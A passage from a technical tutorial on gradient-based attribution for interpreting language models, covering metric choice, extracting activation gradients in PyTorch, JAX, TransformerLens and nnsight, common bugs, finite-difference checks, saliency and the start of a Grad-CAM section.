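Log-probability behaves better for unlikely words. Its derivative is close to 1 when $p$ is small and vanishes only as $p$ approaches 1. This is still a serious weakness in attribution, because researchers usually study predictions that the model gets right. In the two-word example, suppose a patch would lower the logit of "Mary" by 10. The log-probability gradient predicts a change of −0.01, while the actual change is −3.14. The gradient of the logit difference predicts a change of −10 in that difference, which is exactly right if the logits depend linearly on the activation. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, 0.999 rounds to 1, so a softmax computed in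 that format gives a log-probability derivative of exactly zero.

The loss for a token is its negative log-probability, so its gradients have the same weakness and the opposite sign. A positive gradient of the loss means raising the activation makes the correct token less likely.

The clearest evidence of how much the factor of $1-p$ matters in practice comes from work on training data. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, then used gradients to try to identify which documents had taught it each fact. These are gradients with respect to the weights, but the factor arises at the output and affects gradients at activations just as much. The team replaced log-probability with log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, whose derivative with respect to the right word's logit is 1 however confident the model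 is. (Log-odds compares the right word with all the others together, so with only two words it is the logit difference.) In one setting with 50 documents per fact, a simple method based on dot products of gradients recovered 1% of the right documents using the ordinary loss and 35% using log-odds. Combining log-odds with counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised this to 100%. The gain on an outside benchmark was smaller, at up to 4.9-fold.

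Changing the metric removes only the saturation at the output. A saturated softmax inside an attention layer still blocks gradients, whatever the metric.

Both activation-patching guides prefer the logit difference, and the argument for it seems stronger for gradients than for patching, because a gradient estimate depends on the metric being roughly linear. Heimersheim and Nanda also advise computing and comparing several metrics, since each takes little computation once the forward pass is done. With gradients, each additional metric needs its own backward pass, though all the metrics can share one forward pass.

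### Divergence from the original output

All the metrics so far require the researcher to name a right answer. KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence does not. It measures how far the model's whole output distribution $p$ has moved from a reference distribution $p^*$, usually that of the clean run:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_j p^*_j \log \frac{p^*_j}{p_j}$$

KL divergence applies to any task and penalises every departure from the original behaviour, including improvements. Zhang and Nanda consider it a reasonable metric for activation patching, though there it also picks up variation unrelated to the task.

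The divergence fails completely for gradients taken at the clean run. Its derivative at logit $j$ is $p_j - p^*_j$, which is zero for every word when the two distributions are the same. This is because the divergence is never negative and equals zero at the clean run, so it has a minimum there. In the two-word case with $p = 0.5$, shifting one logit by 1 gives a divergence of 0.12, but shifting it by 0.1 gives only 0.00125. A shift ten times smaller has roughly a hundredth of the effect, so there is no first-order effect for a gradient to measure.

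The gradients on the toy network's corrupted run are zero for the same reason, since $M = r_1^2$ is at its minimum there. If the metric were $r_1$, the gradient at the neuron would be 2, and the estimated effect of setting the neuron to its clean value of 1 would also be 2, which is the exact effect.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2024) avoids the problem by using task-specific metrics such as the logit difference. Another option is to keep the clean output as the reference but take the gradient at the corrupted run, where the two distributions differ.

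Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, average the gradients at five blends of the clean and corrupted inputs. Most of these blends give a different output from the clean run, so the KL gradient is no longer zero. They used the averaged gradients to choose which connections between components to keep in GPT-2 small, and corrupted the rest. On a task that involved completing phrases such as "diamonds, and other" with the right category, the KL version recovered the model's full performance with 2,000 of its 32,491 connections. Ordinary attribution patching with a difference in probabilities recovered about half. The two methods differ in both the metric and the points where the gradients are taken, so the improvement can't be attributed to KL alone. Hanna and colleagues are also wary of the result because connections chosen using real patching did not do as well,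 which suggests that the KL version may have left out parts of the model that lower its performance.

### Jacobian Scopes

It is also possible to use the curvature of the KL divergence instead of its slope. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, do this with a single backward pass. Let $y$ be the final hidden vector after normalisation, and $W$ the unembedding matrix. A small change $\delta$ in $y$ produces a divergence of about $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top F \delta$, where

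$$F = W^\top\big(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W$$

is the Fisher information matrix. Its leading eigenvector $u_1$ is the direction in which a small change in $y$ alters the output distribution most. Liu and colleagues compute $u_1$ from the run, hold it constant, and differentiate the metric $u_1^\top y$. With a vocabulary of two words, $u_1$ is simply the difference between the two unembedding vectors, rescaled, so the method reduces to a logit difference. With a full vocabulary it finds the main contrast in the model's output without being told which words to compare. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, however, so the scores show how strongly a token influences the prediction but not in which direction.

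They compare three metrics of this kind, each of which multiplies $y$ by a fixed vector:

| Version | Metric | What it explains | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | target word's unembedding vector times $y$ | one word's logit | studying bias or the meaning of a prompt |
| Fisher Scope | $u_1^\top y$ | the whole distribution | translation and other tasks with several good next words |
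| Temperature Scope | length of $y$ | how peaked the distribution is | forecasting series of numbers |

In each case the score of an input token is the length of the gradient vector at its embedding. To test the scores, Liu and colleagues zeroed out the top-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measured how far the log-probability of the right word fell. They tested six models on two datasets, one of story passages and one of German-to-English translation. The best Scope significantly outperformed the best established gradient method in 10 of the 12 model-dataset pairs. One of the other two results was inconclusive, and integrated gradients did better in the other.

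Part of that advantage could come from the way the scores are calculated. Comparing Fisher Scope with Semantic Scope isolates the choice of metric, since the two differ only in the vector. Fisher Scope did better in all 12 combinations, by 0.01 to 0.14, though the smallest gaps are within the margin of error. On the same scale, random choices score 0.18 to 0.42 and the best methods score 0.80 to 1.86. It is still somewhat surprising that a metric with no information about the right word predicts that word's fall better than the word's own logit does. The suggested explanation is that the tokens that move the whole distribution are also the ones its likely words depend on.

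### Readouts from inside the model

The metric can be a quantity inside the model instead of one computed from its output. Heimersheim and Nanda mention the attention that a particular head pays to the right name, the activation of a neuron or SAE feature, and the projection of an activation onto a probe, a direction trained to detect some property. Such a metric helps find what controls a component already known to matter. For example, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) differentiates the activation of a later feature with respect to earlier ones, as a step toward a graph of features.

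The backward pass starts at the readout, so everything computed after it has zero gradient. If the metric in the toy network is the neuron $a$, the gradient at $r_1$ is zero because $r_1$ comes later. At $r_0$ the gradient is 1 on the clean run but 0 at $x = 0.5$, where the neuron is off. If the metric is instead the neuron's input, $r_0 - 1$, the gradient at $r_0$ is 1 in both cases. Using the input instead also works for SAE features that are off. Attention weights saturate near 0 and 1, as probabilities do, so the score before the softmax is a better metric.

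A probe makes a convenient metric because its output before any final sigmoid is linear in the activation. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) attaches a probe to the last layer, differentiates its output with respect to SAE features, and multiplies each gradient by the feature's activation to choose features for steering the model. But a probe can detect information that the model never uses. A feature's high score under a probe metric is therefore evidence about the probe's output, and showing that the model's behaviour depends on the feature requires a separate test. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separates the features that a probe reads from those that drive behaviour, which it identifies with interventions.

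### What has to stay fixed

The metric must be the same function in every run being compared. People most often break this rule by defining it as the logit of whichever token scores highest. That token is "Mary" on the clean sentence and "John" on the corrupted one, so the two gradients are of different logits. The target tokens should be chosen once, by token ID. In GPT-2, " Mary" with a leading space is a different token from "Mary" without one, and choosing the wrong one gives a plausible but irrelevant gradient.

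Numbers taken from other runs must enter the metric as constants. Zhang and Nanda, for instance, rescale the logit difference so that 0 matches the corrupted run and 1 the clean run:

$$\frac{M - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In this ratio, gradients should flow only through $M$. If the code differentiates at the clean run and computes $M_{\text{clean}}$ from the same graph, the ratio is always 1 and its gradient is zero. A stop-gradient on $M_{\text{clean}}$ prevents this. The reference distribution in a KL divergence also needs a stop-gradient.

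Finally, a metric that covers several tokens or examples needs a stated rule for combining them. Taking a mean over 100 examples makes every gradient 100 times smaller than taking a sum, which is harmless if readers know which was used. Unequal weighting is harder to notice. *GAW-PO* (2026), a paper on training models from preferences, points out that the absolute values of the derivatives of a token's log-probability with respect to its logits add up to $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. For a continuation with four tokens at $p = 0.999$ and one at $p = 0.1$, that total is 0.002 for each of the four and 1.8 for the fifth, so the gradient of the summed log-probability would almost entirely reflect the fifth token. *GAW-PO* divides each token's gradient by $2(1-p)$ to even out the weights.

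The sign of a score also matters when averaging over examples. If an activation raises the metric by 0.5 on one sentence and lowers it by 0.5 on another, the average score is 0, but the average absolute score is 0.5. Syed and colleagues average absolute scores, which finds components that affect the metric in either direction but doesn't show whether they raise or lower it.

### Sampled text and judges' verdicts

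Often the behaviour of interest is a property of a whole response, such as whether the model refuses a request or whether a judge (a person or another model) rates the answer as honest. Neither can be differentiated directly, because generating text means picking one token at each step, and no gradient passes through that choice. Accuracy also lacks a useful gradient. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) notes that a yes-or-no score for whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence has a gradient that is either zero or undefined.

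The usual way round this is to score a fixed continuation. The researcher generates or writes a response once, appends its tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to the prompt $x$, and runs the model on the whole sequence. The metric is the log-probability of the response:

$$M = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This is a smooth function of the activations and takes one forward and one backward pass, however long the response is. A difference between two fixed continuations, such as a refusal and a helpful answer, works like a logit difference. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* uses one for pairs of sentences such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". It then applies the loss $-\log \sigma(m)$ to the difference $m$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This loss weights each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-m)$, so a pair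 with a difference of 6.9 has a weight of 0.001. The gradient therefore vanishes again for confident predictions, which using $m$ directly would avoid.

The gradient for a fixed continuation shows only what makes that particular wording more or less likely, although a model can refuse in many different ways. It also doesn't show how changing an activation would alter the text the model goes on to write. Nguyen argues that tests of such scores should also keep the response fixed, by changing the prompt and rescoring the original response, since generating a new one would test something else.

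The response's earlier tokens are also inputs to the later predictions, and they can receive much of the attribution. When Nguyen scored all the tokens before each predicted word, the model's own output received 29% of the total and the user's question 25%. Many of the earlier output tokens were responses to the question, so its 25% share is not evidence that it hardly mattered. Excluding the output tokens from the scoring while keeping them in the run changed nearly half of the top five prompt tokens.

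If the judge's verdict itself is what matters, its *average* over many sampled responses can be differentiated. The gradient equals the average of each response's verdict multiplied by the gradient of that response's log-probability. The judge only has to supply a number for each response, so it need not be differentiable. The estimate is noisy and may need many samples before the scores of individual activations stabilize.

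## Getting gradients out of PyTorch and JAX models

PyTorch computes the gradient at every activation between the metric and the start of the graph, then discards nearly all of them. Keeping the ones of interest takes a line or two of extra code. JAX doesn't attach gradients to values. It differentiates a function with respect to its arguments, so the code has to make the activation, or an array of zeros added to it, an argument. Many mistakes produce a plausible but wrong number instead of an error message, so it helps to check at least one gradient against a finite-difference estimate.

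### Leaf tensors and discarded gradients

Each tensor, PyTorch's array type, has a `requires_grad` flag that turns on gradient tracking. A tensor is a leaf unless it is the result of an operation with at least one tracked input. Weights and inputs are therefore leaves, and an activation computed from tracked weights is a non-leaf tensor. `backward()` stores gradients in `.grad` only for tracked leaves, because training needs no others. Reading `.grad` on a non-leaf tensor gives `None` and a warning.

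The method `retain_grad()` makes an exception for one tensor. On the clean run of the toy network:

```python
import torch

r0 = torch.tensor(2.0, requires_grad=True)   # leaf
a  = torch.relu(r0 - 1)                      # non-leaf
r1 = r0 + 2 * a                              # non-leaf
M  = r1 ** 2

a.retain_grad()
r1.retain_grad()
M.backward()
print(r0.grad, a.grad, r1.grad)              # 24, 16, 8
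```

Without the two `retain_grad()` lines, `r0.grad` would still be 24 but the other two would be `None`. The calls have to come before `backward()`.

### Four ways to read a gradient in PyTorch

| Method | Where the gradient appears | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| `t.retain_grad()` | in `t.grad` after `backward()` | repeated backward passes add up |
| `t.register_hook(f)` | as the argument of `f` during the backward pass | if `f` returns a tensor, that tensor replaces the gradient |
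| `module.register_full_backward_hook(f)` | as `grad_input` and `grad_output`, two arguments of `f` | `grad_input` can be only part of the gradient |
| `torch.autograd.grad(M, [t])` | as the return value | `t` must be the tensor the model went on to use |

For a short analysis script, `torch.autograd.grad` is often the simplest option. In the toy example, `torch.autograd.grad(M, [a, r1])` replaces the last four lines and returns 16 and 8. It doesn't change any `.grad` fields, including those of the weights. Calling `backward()` on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, fills about half a gigabyte of memory with weight gradients that attribution doesn't use.

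The risk in the last row of the table usually comes from slicing. Suppose `h` is a residual-stream tensor and the script takes `last = h[0, -1]` to get the last token. The model continues from `h`, so the metric doesn't depend on `last`, and requesting the metric's gradient at `last` raises an error. (With `allow_unused=True`, it returns `None` instead.) Taking the gradient at `h` and then slicing it avoids the problem.

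Hooks are functions that PyTorch calls at a set point in a run, and they make it possible to reach activations inside a model without editing its code. A forward hook on a module gets the module's output. It can then put a tensor hook on that output to catch the gradient later:

```python
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("gpt2").eval()
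text = "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to"
ids = tok(text, return_tensors="pt").input_ids
mary, john = tok.encode(" Mary")[0], tok.encode(" John")[0]

grads = {}
def watch(name):
    def forward_hook(module, args, output):
        def tensor_hook(grad):
            grads[name] = grad
        output.register_hook(tensor_hook)
    return forward_hook

handles = [block.register_forward_hook(watch(i))
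           for i, block in enumerate(model.transformer.h)]
logits = model(ids).logits[0, -1]
(logits[mary] - logits[john]).backward()
for handle in handles:
    handle.remove()
```

Afterwards `grads[5]` has shape 1 × 14 × 768, with one gradient vector per token at the output of block 5. In older versions of the transformers library a block returns a tuple, so the hook has to go on `output[0]`. The backward pass reaches the last block first, so code that appends gradients to a list gets them in reverse order. Storing them by name avoids the confusion.

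A module backward hook needs more care. According to *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, PyTorch passes the module's inputs and outputs through identity operations and reads the gradients there. `grad_output` is the gradient at the module's output. `grad_input` is the gradient at its input, but it counts only the path through the module. If a module in the toy network computes $2a$ from $r_0$, its `grad_output` is 8 and its `grad_input` is 16, although the full gradient at $r_0$ is 24, because the other 8 comes through the residual stream, outside the module. `grad_input` at the normalisation layer before an MLP also omits the residual path, so a script should read the gradient at the stream from a block's output.

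The older, similarly named `register_backward_hook` is deprecated because it often returns the wrong gradients. It attaches to the last operation inside the module and returns the gradients for that operation's inputs instead of the module's. According to the forum post, this works for a convolution, because it is a single operation, but fails even for an ordinary linear layer.

Module backward hooks may also fail to fire when you call `torch.autograd.grad`. They attach to operations in the backward graph, and PyTorch warns that this function may not execute the operation that produced a requested tensor. Tensor hooks now fire whenever PyTorch computes the tensor's gradient, a change that *Recent autograd hooks improvements* lists as a bug fix.

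PyTorch's official tutorial *Visualizing Gradients* recommends tensor hooks on module outputs over `retain_grad()`, and gives module hooks as an alternative if the module performs no in-place operations. The tutorial is about monitoring training and doesn't discuss `torch.autograd.grad`, which seems at least as good when the script already has references to the tensors it needs.

### Adding a zero in JAX

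JAX differentiates functions with respect to their arguments. An activation is computed inside the function, so it isn't an argument. You can still get its gradient by adding a zero to the activation and making the zero an argument.

Let $F$ stand for everything the model does after the activation $a$. With a number $\varepsilon$ added, the metric is $F(a + \varepsilon)$, and by the chain rule

$$\left.\frac{\partial F(a+\varepsilon)}{\partial \varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = F'(a)$$

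This is exactly the gradient at $a$, and because $\varepsilon$ is zero the run itself doesn't change. One call can handle several places at once:

```python
import jax

def metric(zeros, x):
    r0 = x + zeros["r0"]
    a  = jax.nn.relu(r0 - 1) + zeros["a"]
    r1 = r0 + 2 * a + zeros["r1"]
    return r1 ** 2

jax.grad(metric)({"r0": 0.0, "a": 0.0, "r1": 0.0}, 2.0)
# r0: 24, a: 16, r1: 8
```

Flax, a neural-network library built on JAX, has a method for this called `perturb`. Flax's *Extracting intermediate values* explains that JAX has no stable way to send information from the backward pass to objects in the forward pass, which is why the library uses added zeros. In its current interface, NNX, the toy network looks like this:

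```python
from flax import nnx

class Toy(nnx.Module):
    def __call__(self, x):
        a = self.perturb("a", jax.nn.relu(x - 1))
        return (x + 2 * a) ** 2

model = Toy()
_, zeros = nnx.capture(model, nnx.Perturbation)(2.0)

def metric(model, zeros, x):
    return nnx.capture(model, nnx.Intermediate, init=zeros)(x)

(_, grads), _ = nnx.grad(metric, argnums=(0, 1), has_aux=True)(
    model, zeros, 2.0)          # grads holds 16 for "a"
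```

The first `capture` runs the model to create zeros of the right shape. The second adds them to the activation during the run that `nnx.grad` differentiates. Later lines of the model have to use the value that `perturb` returns. If they use the original activation, the zeros have no effect on the metric and their gradient is zero. Flax's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a `perturb` method that works the same way in Linen, Flax's older interface.

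Flax requires the run that creates the zeros to have the same batch structure as the run that uses them. In hand-written code, sharing a single zero across the whole batch causes no error, but the resulting gradient is summed over the examples. For toy inputs of 2 and 1.5, a shared zero at the neuron would give 26, while separate zeros would give 16 and 10.

### TransformerLens, nnsight and other libraries

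TransformerLens places an identity module at each named site, so a backward hook there can read the whole gradient at that site. Using the token IDs from the GPT-2 example above:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("gpt2", device="cpu")

grads = {}
def save(grad, hook):
    grads[hook.name] = grad.clone()

with bridge.hooks(bwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.hook_out", save)]):
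    logits = bridge(ids)[0, -1]
    (logits[mary] - logits[john]).backward()
```

The call to `backward()` has to be inside the `with` block, because the library removes the hooks when the block ends. The function `run_with_hooks` removes them after the forward pass, so a later `backward()` leaves the dictionary empty. The `save` function returns nothing because a returned tensor would replace the gradient for all earlier layers. Passing token IDs is safer than passing text, because TransformerLens may put a start token in front of the text and shift every position by one.

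nnsight is a library in which the researcher writes ordinary Python against a model's internal values, without setting up hooks. The current pattern in nnsight's own documentation, adapted to the logit difference, is:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel
model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)

with model.trace(text):
    h = model.transformer.h[5].output
    logits = model.output.logits[0, -1]
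    with (logits[mary] - logits[john]).backward():
        g = h.grad.save()
```

nnsight runs this code alongside the forward pass, waiting at each line until the model reaches the value in question. *NNsight Best Practices*, from NDIF, the project that develops nnsight, therefore requires code to access internal values in the order in which the model computes them. Reading block 5 after the logits fails because the model has already passed it. To get a gradient, the code must assign the activation to a variable before the line that reads the logits. A common mistake is to mention the activation only inside the `backward()` block. Code that needs gradients from several blocks should read the last block's first, because the backward pass reaches that block first.

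If you take gradients of two metrics from one forward pass, the first backward call must be `backward(retain_graph=True)`, as in plain PyTorch, because PyTorch otherwise frees the saved values after that call. With `remote=True`, the same code can run on NDIF's servers, which is useful for models too large for the researcher's own hardware.

Older nnsight examples use `.output[0]` because GPT-2 blocks used to return tuples. Blocks now return a plain tensor, so `[0]` selects the first example in the batch. This creates a side branch that has the same problem as the slice described earlier.

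Captum and TDHook provide ready-made attribution methods. In *TDHook*, Poupart (2025) describes Captum as the most widely used interpretability library for PyTorch, with more than 30 methods but no general way to edit activations. TDHook, Poupart's own library, has over 25 methods and supports such editing. In Poupart's benchmark, it ran integrated gradients for several targets up to twice as fast as Captum. Poupart chose which features to compare in order to highlight TDHook's strengths, but it seems fair to say that nnsight and TransformerLens supply raw gradients, while Captum supplies attribution scores.

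### When part of the graph is missing

PyTorch records an operation only if at least one of its inputs requires a gradient. Researchers often freeze a model's weights with `model.requires_grad_(False)`. Token IDs can't require gradients because they are integers, so when a frozen model runs on them, PyTorch records nothing. Calling `backward()` then raises an error that the metric "does not require grad", and `retain_grad()` fails similarly.

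Unfreezing the weights would work, but it is cheaper to start the graph at the embeddings:

```python
model.requires_grad_(False)
emb = model.get_input_embeddings()(ids).requires_grad_()
logits = model(inputs_embeds=emb).logits[0, -1]
```

Here `model` is again the transformers version of GPT-2. PyTorch now records everything after `emb` and computes no weight gradients. The graph can also start at a later layer. An nnsight example on PyPI calls `requires_grad_(True)` on a hidden state. If the model's weights are frozen, this gives gradients only from that layer onward, which saves memory if you don't need them for earlier layers.

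The same error appears when the forward pass runs in no-grad mode, which turns recording off. The cause can be far from the failing line, such as a `torch.set_grad_enabled(False)` at the top of a notebook. Setting `requires_grad` on the inputs doesn't help, because the mode overrides it. The forward pass has to run again with recording on. No-grad mode is fine for a forward pass that supplies only constants, such as the stored activations of a clean run.

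Inference mode is faster and stricter than no-grad mode. PyTorch can't use tensors created in inference mode in any later computation it records for gradients, so even activations stored from a clean run can cause an error. Switching the clean run to no-grad mode solves the problem. `model.eval()` is unrelated to either mode and doesn't turn gradients off.

A detached value is harder to notice. If code calls `.detach()` on an activation, or converts it to a plain number and back, the backward pass stops there but continues along other paths. Detaching the neuron in the toy network changes the gradient at $r_0$ from 24 to 8 without any warning. Researchers sometimes detach values deliberately. The numerical check at the end of this section is the most reliable way to find accidental detaching.

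Cached prefixes can also leave gradients missing. Language models can store the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Suppose the first 13 tokens of the store sentence went through the model in no-grad mode and only the 14th runs with gradients. The gradients at token 14 are correct, because with causal attention that token can't influence the earlier ones. But the earlier tokens have no gradients, and the tensors have one position instead of 14. Running the whole sentence in one pass with `use_cache=False` restores the missing gradients.

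### When the gradient belongs to another value

An in-place operation overwrites a tensor instead of creating a new one. Some model code updates the residual stream this way:

```python
h = r0.clone()
h.register_hook(early)        # receives 24
h += 2 * torch.relu(h - 1)    # h now holds r1
h.register_hook(late)         # receives 8
M = h ** 2
M.backward()
```

Both hooks are on the same Python variable, yet they receive different gradients. *Autograd and Mutation* (ezyang, 2026) explains that PyTorch builds the backward graph as if the edit had created a new tensor, then makes `h` point to the new place in the graph. A hook registered before the edit stays attached to the old place, so `early` gets the gradient at $r_0$ and `late` gets the gradient at $r_1$. Each gradient is correct for the value `h` held when that hook was registered.

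An in-place edit can cause a script to pair a gradient with the wrong activation. If the script stored a reference to `h` before the edit, it would find 4 there afterwards instead of 2, and would multiply 4 by the gradient, 24. Cloning activations when storing them prevents this, as does registering hooks only after all edits. PyTorch raises an error if an edit overwrites a value that the backward pass needs, but in this example the backward pass doesn't need the old value.

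Edits to part of a tensor are safe in the same sense. If a patch overwrites one token with `h[:, 9] = new`, PyTorch updates the graph for the whole tensor, so no gradient flows to the old value at token 9, but gradients still flow to the other tokens. PyTorch also updates the graph for other slices of the tensor the next time the code uses them, as ezyang describes.

With attention patterns, the tensor may never exist. Fast attention routines compute a head's output in small pieces and never store the full table of weights. Hugging Face's *Attention Interface* lists several such routines for the transformers library, alongside a plain version called "eager". Under a fast routine, a request for attention patterns returns nothing or raises an error, depending on the version. Loading the model with `attn_implementation="eager"` and calling it with `output_attentions=True` makes the patterns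 available as tensors:

```python
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "gpt2", attn_implementation="eager").eval()
out = model(ids, output_attentions=True)
logits = out.logits[0, -1]
g = torch.autograd.grad(logits[mary] - logits[john], out.attentions)
```

This takes more memory on long inputs. The fast routine is enough for gradients at the residual stream or at the queries, keys and values.

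### When the numbers are off

`backward()` adds to whatever is already in `.grad`. Running it twice on the toy network, with `retain_graph=True` the first time, leaves 32 at the neuron instead of 16. If the two passes use different metrics, `.grad` holds the sum of their gradients, and the mistake isn't apparent from the result. Setting `.grad` to `None` between calls prevents this, as does using `torch.autograd.grad` instead. The problem mainly affects tensors reused between runs, such as a stored embedding, because each forward pass creates new activation tensors with an empty `.grad`.

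In a language model, each example's metric normally depends only on that example's activations, so *summing* the metric over the batch and running one backward pass gives every example its own gradient, in its own row. Training code usually takes the mean instead, which divides each gradient by the batch size. For toy inputs of 2 and 1.5, the sum gives gradients of 16 and 10 at the neuron, and the mean gives 8 and 5. The usual symptom is that scores change with the batch size. If the final batch is smaller, its examples get larger scores than the rest. Layers that mix examples, such as batch normalisation in training mode, make one example's metric depend on other examples' activations, so even the sum no longer separates their gradients.

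Dropout is easy to test for because, if it is still on, two runs on the same input give noticeably different gradients. `model.eval()` turns it off, but no-grad mode doesn't, so a clean run in no-grad mode can still apply dropout.

Low precision produces wrong zeros, infinities and noise. The 16-bit format float16 can't represent positive numbers smaller than about 0.00000006, so small gradients become exactly zero. Multiplying the metric by a constant such as 1,000 and dividing the gradients by it afterward can prevent this, if the larger gradients don't overflow. The bfloat16 format has a much wider range but only two to three significant digits, so rounding errors can build up over many layers. The simplest remedy is to use 32-bit numbers. If the model is too large for that, the error can be estimated roughly by comparing 16-bit and 32-bit gradients on a few examples or on a smaller model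 of the same family.

When PyTorch's `torch.utils.checkpoint` reruns part of the forward pass, the forward hooks in that part run again. A hook that appends activations to a list then stores duplicates, and one that counts tokens or changes behaviour after its first call gives wrong results. Short prompts rarely need checkpointing, so turning it off is usually best. If memory limits require checkpointing, storing results by name makes the second call overwrite the first with the same values.

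PyTorch has two versions of checkpointing, and the option `use_reentrant=False` selects the one with fewer restrictions. According to PyTorch's documentation, the other version raises an error in the backward pass if the recomputed part contains detached tensors, which are common in attribution code.

### Comparing with a finite difference

A finite difference checks a gradient without the backward pass. It is the change in the metric divided by a small change in the activation, after rerunning the rest of the model with the changed activation. On the clean run of the toy network, moving $a$ from 1 to 1.01 while $r_0$ stays at 2 raises $r_1$ from 4 to 4.02 and $M$ from 16 to 16.1604. The finite difference is 0.1604 / 0.01 = 16.04, compared with a gradient of 16.

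The added zero is a convenient place to apply the nudge:

```python
def metric(zero):
    r0 = torch.tensor(2.0, dtype=torch.float64)
    a = torch.relu(r0 - 1) + zero
    return (r0 + 2 * a) ** 2

(metric(0.01) - metric(0.0)) / 0.01      # 16.04
(metric(0.01) - metric(-0.01)) / 0.02    # 16.00

zero = torch.zeros((), dtype=torch.float64, requires_grad=True)
torch.autograd.gradcheck(metric, (zero,))    # True
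```

For a nudge of size $h$, the slope is exactly $16 + 4h$, which approaches 16 as $h$ shrinks. The second estimate is exact because nudging in both directions cancels the $4h$. The last line uses `gradcheck`, a function in PyTorch's *Automatic differentiation package* (2016) that compares gradients with finite differences. `gradcheck` tests derivatives with respect to a function's inputs, and the added zero turns an internal activation into an input.

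A very small nudge can make the slope less accurate because of rounding error. In 32-bit arithmetic, a nudge of one millionth gives a slope of 15.26 on the toy network, where the correct gradient is 16. In bfloat16, even the nudge of 0.01 fails because $r_1$ rounds back to 4, so $M$ doesn't change and the slope is 0, although the gradient is still correct. It is best to run the check in 64-bit numbers where possible, and otherwise to try several nudge sizes and look for a range where the slope stays steady.

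In GPT-2 small, checking each of the 768 entries of a residual-stream vector separately would take hundreds of forward passes. A single random direction tests them together. Let $g$ be the gradient and $u$ a random vector of length 1. Two forward passes, with $hu$ added to the activation and then subtracted from it, should give

$$\frac{M(x + hu) - M(x - hu)}{2h} \approx g \cdot u$$

Nudging the activation along $g$ gives a larger signal but can miss an error. If a stray `.detach()` has removed a part of the gradient orthogonal to what remains, the measured slope along $g$ still matches the predicted one. Two or three random directions would almost certainly expose the error. An early layer is the best place for the test, because a break anywhere between that layer and the metric can then affect the result. The test can't detect a wrong target token or a mean in place of a sum, since both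 are part of the metric that the finite difference measures.

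## Scores from a single gradient

Even a correct gradient is only a rate, the change in the metric per unit of change in the activation. To turn it into an attribution score, a researcher has to decide how large a change in the activation to consider. Three choices are common, and the resulting scores measure different things. In the table, $g$ is the gradient at an activation $a$, and $a'$ is the value of the same activation in another run.

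| Score | Formula | What it measures | Toy neuron, clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | $\lvert g\rvert$ | sensitivity of the metric to a small nudge | 16 |
| Gradient times activation | $g \cdot a$ | approximate fall in the metric if the activation were zero | 16 (true fall: 12) |
| Attribution patching | $g \cdot (a' - a)$ | approximate change in the metric if the activation took the value $a'$ | −16 (true change: −12) |

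The three scores have the same size here only because the neuron is at 1 in the clean run and at 0 in the corrupted run. At $x = 0.5$, the neuron's saliency is 2 but its gradient times activation is 0, because the neuron is already off and zeroing it would change nothing.

### Saliency

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the saliency of each pixel in an image. Their metric was the classifier's score for one class, before the softmax. They ran one backward pass to the image and took the absolute value of each derivative. A colour pixel has three values, so they used the largest of its three absolute derivatives.

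The justification starts from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels. The size of each weight shows how strongly the score depends on that pixel. A deep network is nonlinear, but near any given image its score is approximately linear in the pixels, with the gradient as the weights. High saliency therefore means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot.

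Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to locate objects, although their network was trained only on class labels. On a 2013 benchmark, the method had an error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winning system, which was trained on object positions.

Saliency is harder to interpret at hidden activations because they have no common scale. Suppose someone rewrites the toy network so that the neuron outputs $10a$ and the next line multiplies it by 0.2 instead of 2. The network computes the same function, but the gradient at the neuron falls from 16 to 1.6. A ranking of neurons by saliency can therefore change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Gradient times activation doesn't change, because the activation is 10 times larger and the gradient is 10 times smaller.

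For a vector such as the residual stream, the usual saliency score is the length of the gradient, as in the Jacobian Scopes described earlier. It equals the metric's greatest rate of change per unit of movement in any direction. Rotating the stream leaves this length unchanged but can change the largest entry or the sum of absolute entries. Taking the maximum is reasonable for three colour channels because each has its own meaning, but the 768 entries of a GPT-2 residual vector have no such individual meanings.

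### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM applies gradients to a hidden layer of an image classifier. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer, which still has a coarse spatial layout but responds to object parts and not just edges. Each of its channels is a small grid of activations, 14 × 14 in the network they tested. With $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at grid position $(i,j)$ and $Z$ for the number of positions, the method computes

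$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial M}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

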